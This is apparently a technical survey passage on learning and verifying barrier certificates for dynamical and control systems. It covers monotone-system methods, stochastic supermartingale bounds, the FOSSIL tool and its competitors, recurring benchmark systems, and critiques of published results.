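In an example with a two-segment road, densities range from 0 to 50, initial densities are at most 10, and a density above 40 is unsafe. Alavi and colleagues use four boxes, the largest of which is [0, 40]². The ordinary condition fails on this box because its lowest corner (0, 0) is an initial state, but one step from its highest corner (40, 40) raises the first density to 41.7, which is unsafe.

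They therefore use the K-inductive condition. With K = 100, the same four boxes are enough, and training takes 0.05 seconds. From (40, 40), the first density rises to about 46 and then falls to about 20 within the 100 steps. Every trajectory that starts below (40, 40) stays below this one.

The larger experiments give these results, averaged over ten runs:

| System | State variables | K | Simulator samples | Time |
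|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators, power-grid network | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Oscillators, all coupled | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,100 s |

FOSSIL did not converge within 12 hours on any of these systems, and the Lipschitz-based method ran out of memory. Neither method uses the systems' monotonicity, so the comparison measures how much using it helps.

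Every sample count equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables. This fits n corners for the unsafe set plus three simulated trajectories of K steps. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n, assuming that the number of boxes does not grow with n. Their benchmarks do not quite meet this assumption. A state is unsafe if at least one variable is too high, so the unsafe set needs a separate box for each variable. The count still grows linearly because each of these boxes contributes a single corner.

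The theorem's main limitation is its assumption about the boxes. When Alavi and colleagues used the ordinary condition on the two-segment road, refinement ended with 103,000 boxes.

The safety problems are also much easier than their size suggests. For the 1,000-segment road, B = max(x₁, …, xₙ) − 10 is an ordinary barrier certificate. If every density is 10 and the inflow is at its maximum of 7.5, the next density is 9.97 in the first segment and 10 in all others. Because the dynamics are monotone, no state with densities of at most 10 can lead to a density above 10. One simulator query is enough to prove this for any number of segments, and a bound of 18 works the same way for the two-segment road.

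The oscillators have a similar certificate, B = max(x₁, …, xₙ) − 0.3, which separates the initial phases, at most π/16, from the unsafe ones, above π/8. With zero control input, the largest phase never rises, because the coupling between the oscillators vanishes when all phases are equal.

Alavi and colleagues' network takes the minimum of several monotone branches, one of which receives only the largest state variable, so the simple certificate's form is built in. This may explain why, in an ablation, two other monotone architectures failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours on the 1,000-segment road and the 2,000-variable population model. The experiments show that training and checking can handle thousands of variables, but they do not include a large system that needs a complicated barrier.

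Several facts must be known before the method starts:

- **The system is monotone.** A simulator can refute this with two queries, but finitely many queries cannot prove it. Alavi and colleagues expect the knowledge to come from physics or network structure.
- **The unsafe set is closed upwards.** An obstacle in the middle of the state space is not.
- **The simulator accepts any state and input.** Recorded trajectories of a real system may not contain the required corners.

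Neural feedback can break monotonicity. If the controller in the running example, u = −2·tanh(x), reads the state only every h time units, the closed loop is monotone only for h up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. When Alavi and colleagues train a controller together with the barrier, they require the controller to be monotone, so the control input never falls as the state rises. Stabilising feedback often violates this requirement, as −2·tanh(x) does.

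One argument for assuming monotonicity is that it loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But building the embedding requires separating the interactions that raise a variable from those that lower it, and a black-box simulator does not provide the knowledge needed to do this. The larger system can also reach states that the original cannot, so it may be unsafe when the original is safe.

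### Candidates from simulation, proofs from a solver

When a formula for the dynamics exists, simulations can supply a candidate certificate and a solver can prove that it is valid. In Ratschan's counterexample loop, a numerical optimiser looks for violations from 16 random starting points. When it finds no more, the program RSolver checks the final candidate by splitting boxes, as dReal does. Soundness depends only on this last check, so simulation errors cannot make the method accept an invalid certificate.

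He tested eight continuous systems with two to nine state variables, and RSolver accepted the candidate every time. The final check took at most 0.41 seconds, but finding the nine-variable candidate took 1,341 seconds, most of it in the solver that fits the coefficients. On these examples, heuristic search produced candidates with enough margin to make the proof easy. Five of the eight barriers are linear, including all those with more than three variables, which also makes the check easier.

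Four of the results are hard to reproduce from the paper. The smallest of the four scalable examples has the printed equation ẋ₁ = 1 + x₂ + x₃ and a printed barrier of approximately 0.13 − x₁. At x₂ = x₃ = −10, which is inside the stated domain, the barrier increases at a rate of about 19 where it equals zero, so it is not valid for the system as printed. The paper probably has a misprint in the equations or the domain.

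Ratschan's method also runs when the dynamics are available only as a simulator, because the search needs only simulations and values of f. RSolver then has no equations to check, so the result remains an unverified candidate.

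## Noisy systems and bounds on the probability of failure

If random disturbances, such as wind gusts, are modeled as Gaussian noise w, so that the next state is x⁺ = f(x) + w, a large enough w can carry the state out of any bounded region. No bounded region is then forward invariant, but a certificate can still bound the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state. The bound holds for every initial state, and the probability is taken only over the noise.

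### Conditions on the expected next value

In this setting the value of B serves as a bound on a probability, so B uses a different scale from the certificates above. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, require:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
2. B(x) ≤ γ for every initial state x;
3. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x;
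4. E[B(x⁺)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x, where E is the average over the noise.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most γ + cH. If we freeze the system at the first unsafe state it reaches, the average value of B is at most γ at the start and rises by at most c per step, so it is at most γ + cH after H steps. B is at least 1 if the system has reached an unsafe state by then. Since B is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability that B is at least 1 is at most its average value.

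For example, adding noise w with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to the earlier closed loop gives x⁺ = 0.9x + w. Initial states have |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states have |x| ≥ 2. For B = x²/4, γ is 0.0625. The average next value of B is (0.81x² + 0.01)/4, which is at most B(x) + 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. The failure probability is at most 0.0875 over 10 steps and 0.3125 over 100 steps. The bound reaches 1 at 375 steps, so it is useless from then on.

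The system's actual failure probability is much lower than this bound. If w is Gaussian, B = exp(5x² − 20) also satisfies the conditions, with γ ≈ 7·10⁻⁹ and c ≈ 1.1·10⁻¹⁰, so the failure probability over 100 steps is below 2 in 100 million. A low certified probability of safety may come from a poorly shaped B rather than a dangerous system.

### Bounds for all time

If c = 0, the values of B form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The bound γ then holds for every H, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most γ, a result known as Ville's inequality.

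Suppose each step multiplies x by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so B = |x|/2 satisfies the conditions with c = 0. From |x| ≤ 0.5, the probability of ever reaching |x| ≥ 2 is at most 1/4. A worst-case proof of safety is impossible because four factors of 1.5 in a row take the state from 0.5 to 2.53.

Unlike most noise, the noise in this example vanishes at x = 0. Mathiesen and colleagues note that noise with unbounded support eventually drives the system into the unsafe set with probability 1. Bounded noise also causes a difficulty. At the state where B is smallest, the average next value of B cannot be lower, so c = 0 requires B to have this same minimal value at every possible next state.

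Reach-avoid certificates solve this by dropping the fourth condition inside a target set. They bound the probability that the system reaches the target before any unsafe state, but they don't cover what happens after it arrives.

### Averaging a network over the noise

If B is a network, E[B(f(x) + w)] usually has no closed form. Training can estimate it by averaging over sampled noise, but a proof needs an upper bound. The usual method divides the range of w into cells, multiplies an upper bound on B(f(x) + w) over each cell by the cell's probability, and adds the results.

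For B = |x|/2 at x = 0, with f(0) = 0 and w uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the true average is 0.075. Constant bounds give 0.15 with two cells and 0.1125 with four. Linear bounds give exactly 0.075 with two cells, because B is linear on each of them. Averaging a linear function over a cell requires only the cell's probability and the mean of w within it, and both have formulas for Gaussian noise with independent components.

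Mathiesen and colleagues compute such linear bounds by bound propagation on cells that cover both the state and the noise. The constant c is the largest possible rise over all the safe regions. A loose bound in a single region can therefore raise c for the whole system, and the horizon H multiplies the error.

Partitioning Gaussian noise also produces cells of infinite width, where linear bounds may not exist. Mathiesen and colleagues set B to 0 outside the domain, reasoning that the process stops there. But their definition of safety counts leaving the domain as a failure, which B = 0 ignores. Setting B to 1 there would correct this. The choice makes little difference in their benchmarks, where the state is very unlikely to leave the domain.

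If B is a polynomial, its expected value can be computed without dividing the noise into cells. For zero-mean Gaussian w with variance σ², E[(y + w)²] = y² + σ², and higher powers also give polynomials in y. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues use this in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) for closed loops in which f itself is a neural network. They divide the state space into regions, compute linear bounds on f in each, and use an SOS program to find a B that satisfies the fourth condition for every y between those bounds.

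### Certified probabilities over a finite horizon

Mathiesen and colleagues trained barriers with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons for systems without neural controllers. They compared them with SOS barriers of degree up to 15 over a horizon of 10 steps:

| System | State variables | Best SOS barrier | Neural barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.99976 | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 0.681 | 0.992 |
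| Dubins car | 3 | 0 or no result | 0.870 |

The neural method took a few hours per system, whereas SOS took minutes on the linear one. The value of 0.1 printed for the linear system's noise must be a standard deviation. If it were the variance, as the notation suggests, the state could leave the safe disc in one step with probability about 2 percent, and both certificates would be wrong.

The car example shows how loose the bound can be. The car moves 0.1 units per step, and noise affects only its heading. It starts 0.95 units from the nearest unsafe position, and its first step runs parallel to the edge of the unsafe region. In ten steps it can therefore get at most 0.9 units closer, which is not enough to reach an unsafe position. The 13 percent missing from the guaranteed probability of safety comes entirely from the certificate.

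Mazouz and colleagues tested larger networks, using barriers of degree 4. For a pendulum, they certified a safety probability of 0.995 with one layer of 64 neurons, but only 0.492 with five layers. For a cart-pole model with four state variables and 128 neurons, the certified probability was 0.599 after 225 minutes of computation. For a model with six state variables, it was 0.088.

They don't state a time horizon for these figures, which match the formula for a single step. For the cart-pole, c is 0.385, so the bound becomes useless by the third step.

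The results with a corrective controller are more useful. In each region where c is too large, a linear program chooses an extra input that steers the state towards the minimum of B. This reduced c to 10⁻⁶ in every test with linear bounds, and the certified probability was about 0.95 or higher in all but one of those tests. At that value of c, extending the horizon by 1,000 steps lowers the certified probability by only 0.001. One pendulum model needed the extra input in 24 percent of its regions. These probabilities apply to the network models, not to the simulators they imitate.

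### Learned supermartingales

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train a neural controller together with a network V. To certify a probability p, they require V to be at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by at least some ε > 0 per step. Multiplying V by 1 − p puts it on the earlier scale, with γ = 1 − p and c = 0.

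Since V is never negative, its average cannot fall by ε forever. The system therefore reaches, with probability 1, either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, the probability of reaching such a state is at most 1 − p.

The verifier checks the decrease condition on a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between grid points. It bounds the expected value over the noise by dividing the noise space into cells and bounding the certificate by a constant on each cell. States that violate the condition are added to the training data.

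The method certified probabilities of 93.3 percent for a linear system, 92.1 percent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task. The comparison method extended the group's earlier ranking supermartingales, which prove only that the system reaches the target. This method certified 83.4 and 47.9 percent on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

Žikelić and colleagues also started from poorly trained controllers. The method certified none of them when the controller was kept fixed. Training both networks gave 96.7 percent on the linear system and 80.9 percent on collision avoidance, but failed on the pendulum. The linear result is higher than the 93.3 percent reached from a well-trained controller, so these figures partly reflect how well the search went.

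Proving higher probabilities requires a much steeper V. For p = 99.9999 percent, V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and unsafe sets, so its Lipschitz constant is very large and the grid must be very fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent ln V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. If V now denotes this logarithm, the decrease condition becomes ln E[exp V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε.

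A Lipschitz error in the logarithm multiplies the original function by a factor close to 1, whereas the older check subtracts a margin based on the function's steepest slope anywhere. In an example with p = 99.99 percent, the logarithmic check allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants by weighting each neuron by its effect on the output. Their bound for one small network is 4, compared with 10 from the usual product of layer norms.

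The table compares the highest certified probabilities of the two methods. The times are averages for the logarithmic method over ten runs.

| System | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | – | 99.9999% | 454 s |
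| Planar robot | 3 | – | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Preliminary test | 4 | – | 99.99% (5 of 10 runs) | under 90 min |

Both methods use grids over the state space, so the number of state variables remains the main limit. In two dimensions, proving very high probabilities is no longer the obstacle.

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) compares methods for noisy discrete-time systems. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites two extensions to ω-regular properties, such as visiting a region infinitely often.

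### Continuous time

A noisy continuous-time system follows dX = f(X)dt + g(X)dW, where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random fluctuation. The infinitesimal generator replaces the expected change per step. For one state variable, it gives the average rate of change of V as f·V′ + ½g²·V″. The second derivative appears because random movement in both directions raises the average of V wherever V curves upwards. V must therefore be twice differentiable, so it cannot be a ReLU network.

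Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, train a neural certificate V and verify it with interval bounds. If V is at most α on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set, and its generator is negative outside the target, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α/β. They point out that a certificate for a time-stepped model does not carry over to the continuous-time system, because the two behave differently. For instance, under dX = −½X dt + dW the mean of X decays at rate 0.5, but with unit time steps it decays at rate ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

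Their theorem also gives a lower bound on the probability that the system then stays in the target forever, but the printed conditions do not guarantee that bound. A counterexample is dX = (X − X³)dt + X dW, with V = x² and the target |x| ≤ 2. The generator gives 3x² − 2x⁴, which is at most −2 wherever x² ≥ 2. With inner levels of 2 and 4, the theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − 2/4 = 50 percent of staying in the target, but from any nonzero start the state eventually leaves it with probability 1.

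However, the conditions do not restrict the system where x² < 2, and this system tends to move outwards again there. Each new excursion may cross |x| = 2, and from any non-zero start the state eventually does so with probability 1. The bound 1 − 2/4 holds for a single excursion from the inner level, but not for all later time.

### Probability over noise and confidence from samples

According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), guarantees from simulated runs hold only for initial states drawn in the same way as those in the simulations, and they may miss the worst case. A verified supermartingale instead gives one bound on the probability of failure that holds for every initial state, and the proof adds no sampling error.

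The certificate relies on the assumed noise distribution. In the first example, suppose that one step in a million brings a gust of size 3, which carries any state near zero into the unsafe set. The failure probability over 100 steps is then about 1 in 10,000, more than 5,000 times the bound from the exponential B. The bound from x²/4 barely changes, because it depends only on the mean and variance of the noise. *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024) addresses systems whose noise distribution is unknown, so the bound must be based on data.

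## Software tools and benchmarks

Papers that propose a new way to learn barrier certificates usually compare it with FOSSIL, a Python tool from researchers at Oxford and Delft. *FOSSIL* (2021) introduced the original version, which trains a neural barrier certificate or Lyapunov function for a differential equation and checks it with an SMT solver. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presented a rewritten version that handles many more problems. A journal paper with the same main title (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2026) documents release 2.1.

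### How FOSSIL works

FOSSIL divides the counterexample loop described earlier among four components. The learner trains the candidate, together with a controller if the user asks for one. The translator writes the candidate as a formula with rounded coefficients, the verifier calls an SMT solver, and the consolidator adds states near each counterexample to the training data. The user can choose Z3 for purely polynomial problems, or dReal or cvc5, which also accept functions such as sine and the sigmoid.

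The user gives FOSSIL the equations, the property to prove, the domain and other sets, the number of samples from each set, and the size and activations of the certificate network. FOSSIL returns yes or no, and can also return the certificate and controller. "No" means only that the loop reached its limit on rounds, 10 by default, without a proof.

In FOSSIL's Python interface, the user writes the system's equations twice, once for training in PyTorch and once for the solver. A mistake in the PyTorch version leads to bad candidate certificates, which the solver will probably reject, but a mistake in the solver's version is more dangerous because FOSSIL may prove that a different system is safe.

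### What version 2.0 added

The first version proved only stability and safety, and only in continuous time. Version 2.0 covers both properties in discrete time too, and adds cvc5, a command line that reads a configuration file, and five further properties for continuous time:

- **Region of attraction.** Every trajectory from a given set converges to the equilibrium.
- **Stable while avoid.** Trajectories converge and never enter the unsafe set.
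- **Reach while avoid.** Trajectories reach a goal set in finite time and avoid the unsafe set until then. They may enter it afterwards.
- **Reach and stay while avoid.** Trajectories also end up in a final set and remain there.
- **Reach, avoid and remain.** The user specifies both the goal set and the final set, and trajectories stay in the final set from the moment they reach the goal.

Users can define further properties by writing a loss function and the negated conditions for the solver.

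Version 2.0 can also train the controller. The certificate's loss depends on the controller through the Lie derivative, but Edwards and colleagues found that this loss alone did not train the controller reliably when the system has to reach a target. They add to the loss the cosine of the angle between the state x and the velocity f(x), averaged over the samples. The cosine is −1 where the system heads straight for the origin, so the term assumes that the target contains the origin. Over 60 runs on six benchmarks, adding this term raised the success rate from 80 to 97 percent and cut the average time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds.

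The term can also push the controller towards very large inputs. For the plant ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, the velocity at the state (1, 1) is (1, u). The cosine there keeps falling towards −0.71 as u goes to minus infinity, so a more negative u always lowers the loss. Edwards and colleagues mention that a penalty on large inputs could be added.

### One run, from input to certificate

The worked example in the 2023 tool paper is an inverted pendulum with two inputs. With its constants filled in, the plant is

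ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₁, ẋ₂ = 19.62·sin x₁ − 2.67x₂ + u₂,

where x₁ is the angle and x₂ the angular velocity. The property is reach, avoid and remain. All the sets are squares around the origin: |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 2 initially, and must stay at most 3 throughout, reach 0.1 and then stay within 0.2. The user asks for a linear controller, two certificate networks with sigmoid and square activations, and dReal as the solver. (The printed configuration gives one layer size for two activations. The benchmark table lists two layers of six neurons for a certificate of this kind.)

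FOSSIL has to find two functions:

1. V is at most 0 on the initial square and positive on the edge of the safe square. Outside the goal, wherever V ≤ 0, it falls at some minimum rate γ > 0. A trajectory therefore cannot reach the edge and must reach the goal in finite time.
2. B is a barrier certificate that treats the goal as the initial set and everything outside the final square as unsafe.

The run took 50 seconds. The paper plots the two networks without giving their weights, but the problem also has a solution simple enough to check by hand. It uses the controls u₁ = −10x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = −10x₁ − 7.33x₂. Under these controls, r² = x₁² + x₂² falls at a rate of at least 10.3r² throughout the safe square. Then V = r² − 8.5 is −0.5 at the corners of the initial square, at least 0.5 on the edge of the safe square, and falls at a rate of at least 0.1 outside the goal. B = r² − 0.03 is at most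 −0.01 on the goal, positive outside the final square, and falling where it is zero.

A hand proof is possible partly because u₁ acts directly on the angle. A motor on a real pendulum changes only the angular velocity, which makes control harder.

The condition on the edge of the safe square also stops trajectories from escaping the region the solver checked. FOSSIL's plain safety property has no such condition. The circular system meets all the requirements of the safety theorem of Edwards and colleagues, even though its trajectory left the domain and came back through an unsafe state. Users should therefore treat the edge of the domain as unsafe. The command line only supports balls, boxes and balls with a hole as sets, so combining the edge with another unsafe set requires the Python interface.

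### Published results

Edwards and colleagues ran each of 17 benchmarks ten times with different random seeds. The table shows eight of these benchmarks, with times averaged over the successful runs.

| Property | State variables | Control inputs | Time | Of which training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 0 | 124 s | 32 s | 70% |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 12 s | 2.4 s | 90% |
| Safety, discrete time | 2 | 0 | 0.6 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
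| Safety, discrete time | 2 | 2 | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Stable while avoid | 3 | 0 | 2.7 s | 0.1 s | 90% |
| Reach while avoid | 3 | 0 | 15 s | 0.1 s | 90% |
| Reach and stay while avoid | 3 | 0 | 29 s | 0.2 s | 100% |
| Reach, avoid and remain | 2 | 2 | 28 s | 9.4 s | 100% |

With three or more state variables, the solver takes most of the time. Only one of the 17 systems has more than three state variables. It has eight, and its barrier is linear. Nine benchmarks include a trained controller, each with a single hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons.

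Version 2.0 is also more reliable than version 1.0. On the Barr1 benchmark, with a barrier of five sigmoid neurons, the success rate rose from 10 to 100 percent. On Barr3, with two layers of ten neurons, it rose from 50 to 100 percent. The paper credits a better loss function, better communication between the components and leaner code, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Other tools

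The table compares FOSSIL with other software for the same or closely related problems. PRoTECT searches for polynomial barrier certificates by SOS programming and also covers noisy systems. LyZNet trains neural Lyapunov functions and proves regions of attraction, and a suitable level set of such a function also gives a barrier certificate. *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, presents KAN4BC.

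| Tool | Systems | Certificate | Check | Guarantee | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL | continuous or discrete, can train a controller | neural network | Z3, dReal or cvc5 | proof on the domain | release 2.1, archived in 2024 |
| nncontroller | continuous, trains a controller | neural network | iSAT3 | proof on the domain | code for a 2020 paper |
| SOSTOOLS | polynomial | polynomial | semidefinite solver | numerical, needs an exact check | general MATLAB toolbox |
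| PRoTECT | polynomial, with or without noise | polynomial | semidefinite solver | numerical, needs an exact check | 2024 tool |
| LyZNet | continuous | neural Lyapunov function | dReal | proved region of attraction | 2024 tool |
| Ren and colleagues | continuous | ReLU network | list of regions, optimiser, dReal | proof or refutation, if the boundary is connected | code for a 2025 paper |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | continuous | neural network | set bounds during training | proof when the loss is zero | code for a 2026 paper |
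| KAN4BC | continuous | Fourier network | dReal, then a grid | proof if dReal accepts | code for a 2025 paper |

Of these tools, FOSSIL has the best-documented upkeep. Edwards and colleagues list an open-source BSD licence, source code on GitHub, and an archived copy with a Docker image containing the tool and the software it depends on. Others can therefore repeat the published runs even if development stops. Edwards and colleagues also invite outside contributions and plan to support noisy systems and newer verification methods, but give no dates.

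Most of the other programs accompany a single paper, and such code is often not maintained. In 2023, Edwards and colleagues wrote that the competing sound methods either had no available software or were no longer maintained. They therefore compared Fossil 2.0 only with Fossil 1.0, and relied on the older version's comparison with SOSTOOLS.

KAN4BC replaces the usual network with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate activation function for every connection. In the Fourier version, each function has the form a·cos(x) + b·sin(x), with trainable a and b, so the user does not have to choose an activation. dReal checks the candidate certificates. If the loop of training and checking reaches its limit of ten rounds, a grid test that uses a Lipschitz constant replaces dReal.

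The grid test is unsound as printed. It uses the Lipschitz constant of B for all three barrier conditions, but the derivative condition needs a constant for Ḃ. It also checks Ḃ only at grid points where B is exactly 0. For example, suppose the system ẋ = 1 has initial state −1 and unsafe state 1, and B(x) = x. A grid with points at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9 has no point at x = 0, so the test accepts B even though the system reaches the unsafe state. The published results do not depend on this test, because each of the seven certificates took at most four rounds and so came from dReal.

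### The recurring test systems

The same four small systems appear in many papers, under descriptive names or as Barr1 to Barr4. Zhang and colleagues trace each to an earlier publication.

**Darboux (Barr1)** has the dynamics ẋ₁ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂². Initial states have x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and unsafe states satisfy x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0. The Darboux polynomial 5 − 10x₁ + 8x₁² − 12x₂² separates the two sets, but its derivative is 0 on its zero-level set, so it would fail FOSSIL's strict check. The linear function B = 0.6 − 0.65x₁ − x₂ is a barrier certificate. Its derivative on the line B = 0 is −(0.03 + 0.1375x₁ + 0.7325x₁²), which is always negative, and B is at most −0.4 on the initial set and at least 0.21 on the unsafe set. SOSTOOLS found no certificate of degree up to 4 in the 2020 comparison, although this one has degree 1, so the failure must come from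 the search setup or the numerics.

**Exponential (Barr2)** is the system ẋ₁ = e^(−x₁) + x₂ − 1, ẋ₂ = −sin²x₁. It tests whether a method can handle non-polynomial functions.

**Polynomial (Barr3)** is the system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. Its initial and unsafe sets each consist of a disc and two rectangles, so the barrier's zero-level set has to bend around them. Some trajectories leave the domain. For example, both variables grow from the initial state (2, 0) until the state is outside it. These trajectories never come back and enter the unsafe set, but the barrier conditions do not prove this.

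**Obstacle avoidance (Barr4)** models a plane that flies at constant speed and steers around an obstacle by a fixed formula. It has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Zhang and colleagues misprint the initial and unsafe sets. As printed, the unsafe set contains only one state and the initial set runs through the place where the obstacle should be, so anyone repeating the experiment has to take the sets from another source.

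The linear models with four, six and eight variables test how a checker's performance changes as the number of variables grows, with the certificate kept as simple as possible.

### Competitions and newer suites

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems has been one source of shared problems. Two of the seven systems in the KAN4BC experiments come from a collection that Sogokon, Ghorbal and Johnson proposed there in 2016. The workshop also runs a yearly friendly competition with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. The problems in that category, such as adaptive cruise control, spacecraft docking and a quadrotor with 12 state variables, are much closer to engineering practice than Barr1 to Barr4.

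Regular participants in that category, such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV, enclose the reachable states over a fixed period, whereas a barrier certificate covers all later time. A good result in the competition therefore does little to show whether a barrier certificate exists or how hard it would be to find. The safety certificate benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 is more relevant, but it tests only the verification of already trained networks.

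BarrierBench tests whether language models can find barrier certificates. It contains 100 dynamical systems, linear and nonlinear, in continuous and discrete time, and its paper reports valid certificates for more than 90 percent of them. The benchmark's size makes it harder to succeed by tuning a method to a few examples. But some of the "valid" certificates may hold only for a Taylor approximation of the system. A model's training data may also have included textbook systems and their certificates. Testing on new, unpublished systems would rule this out.

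### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Several papers report FOSSIL's performance on the same named problems, which shows how much one tool's results vary. The table gives average times, with success rates below 100 percent in brackets. For the KAN4BC paper, it gives the results over five choices of activation.

| System | Edwards and colleagues, tool paper | Edwards and colleagues, framework paper | Zhang and colleagues | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
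|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 7.1 s | 0.27 s | 8–50 s | 5.7 s (90%) |
| Exponential | – | – | 14 s, 17 s, three failures | 0.1 s |
| Polynomial | 29 s | 14 s | five failures | 1.0 s |
| Linear, 8 variables | 124 s (70%) | 52 s (70%) | – | 48 s (80%) |

Papers that use the same benchmark name may differ in their sets and settings, but the choice of network alone explains much of the spread in reported times. For the Darboux system, the tool paper used five sigmoid neurons and the framework paper used ten linear ones. The linear barrier took a twenty-sixth of the time, which is unsurprising because the system has a linear certificate. This gap is larger than most of the speed-ups that papers claim over one another.

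For the eight-variable row, the solver took 93 seconds in one paper by Edwards and colleagues and 19 seconds in the other. The network, success rate and training time are nearly the same in both papers, so the difference probably comes from hardware or software versions.

Papers also reuse old measurements, as the 2020 comparison did. The two papers report the same average time for FOSSIL 1.0 on Barr3, 101.72 seconds, but different times for version 2.0. The upgrade therefore appears to speed up FOSSIL by a factor of 3.5 in one paper and 7 in the other.

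Average running times over successful runs leave out the time spent on failed ones. FOSSIL 1.0 solved Barr1 with sigmoid neurons once in ten runs, so its "average" of 100 seconds is a single measurement, and a user would need about ten attempts to get one success. Ten runs are also too few to measure reliability well, since a tool that succeeds 74 percent of the time still has a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all ten. Running times also vary widely, from 1.3 to 312 seconds on one region-of-attraction benchmark.

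The comparison between KAN4BC and FOSSIL shows how settings can decide the result. KAN4BC solved all seven problems, while FOSSIL failed on the polynomial system with every activation. To make the test fair, Zhang and colleagues gave both tools the same number of layers and nodes, which for this system meant one hidden layer of 15 neurons. But a Fourier network of that shape applies sines and cosines twice, on the way into the hidden nodes and again on the way out, whereas an ordinary network applies its activation once. With two hidden layers of ten sigmoid neurons, FOSSIL succeeded in every run in both of its developers' papers. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates* reports that the first version had already solved a similar problem, finding a barrier for a polynomial system with non-convex sets in 60 seconds and two rounds.

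On the six problems that both tools solved, FOSSIL took 157 seconds in total with the best of five activations for each problem, while KAN4BC took 587. Most of the difference came from the four-variable system, which FOSSIL solved in 7 seconds with a cosh activation and KAN4BC solved in 300. FOSSIL often failed with a poorly chosen activation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that KAN4BC spares users the search for an activation, but not the claim that it is generally faster.

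These suites contain almost no neural controllers. None of the seven systems in the KAN4BC comparison has one, and most of FOSSIL's own controllers are linear. Tuncali and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues verified larger controllers, but only in individual case studies. No shared benchmark yet varies the size of the controller while keeping the plant and the safety problem fixed, so the published times are not enough to determine how the time needed for a barrier proof grows with controller size.

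## From the verified formula to the running system

A barrier proof applies to a formula in which the controller computes with real numbers, the plant follows its equations exactly, the state is known and, in continuous time, the controller reacts at every instant. The deployed system differs on each of these points, so the proof carries over only if the certificate has enough margin to account for the differences.

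In the running example, suppose an unmodelled disturbance d also acts on the state, so that ẋ = x − 2·tanh(x) + d. For B = x² − 1, the Lie derivative at x = 1 becomes 2·(1 − 2·tanh(1) + d), or about −1.05 + 2d, which is negative as long as d is below 2·tanh(1) − 1 ≈ 0.52. By symmetry, the Lie derivative at x = −1 is negative as long as d is above 1 − 2·tanh(1) ≈ −0.52. B therefore remains valid for every disturbance with |d| ≤ 0.52.

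No other barrier could tolerate a much larger disturbance. A barrier with region |x| ≤ r tolerates disturbances up to 2·tanh(r) − r. This limit peaks at 0.533 for r ≈ 0.88, and a constant disturbance above that value drives every initial state to the unsafe set. Some barriers tolerate much less. The function x² − 3.64 is also a valid certificate for the formula, but it fails once d exceeds 0.006.

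A robust barrier condition builds the margin into the proof. If the disturbance is a vector of length at most D, the condition is

∇B(x)·f(x) + D·‖∇B(x)‖ < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The price is a harder search, because this condition rejects certificates with thin margins, and for a large D there may be none.

### Writing the network into a formula

Trained weights are usually 32-bit floating-point numbers, each of which is an exact fraction. The one nearest to 0.1, for instance, is 13,421,773/134,217,728. A tool can therefore copy a network into a formula without error, but long fractions slow down exact solvers, so tools often round them.

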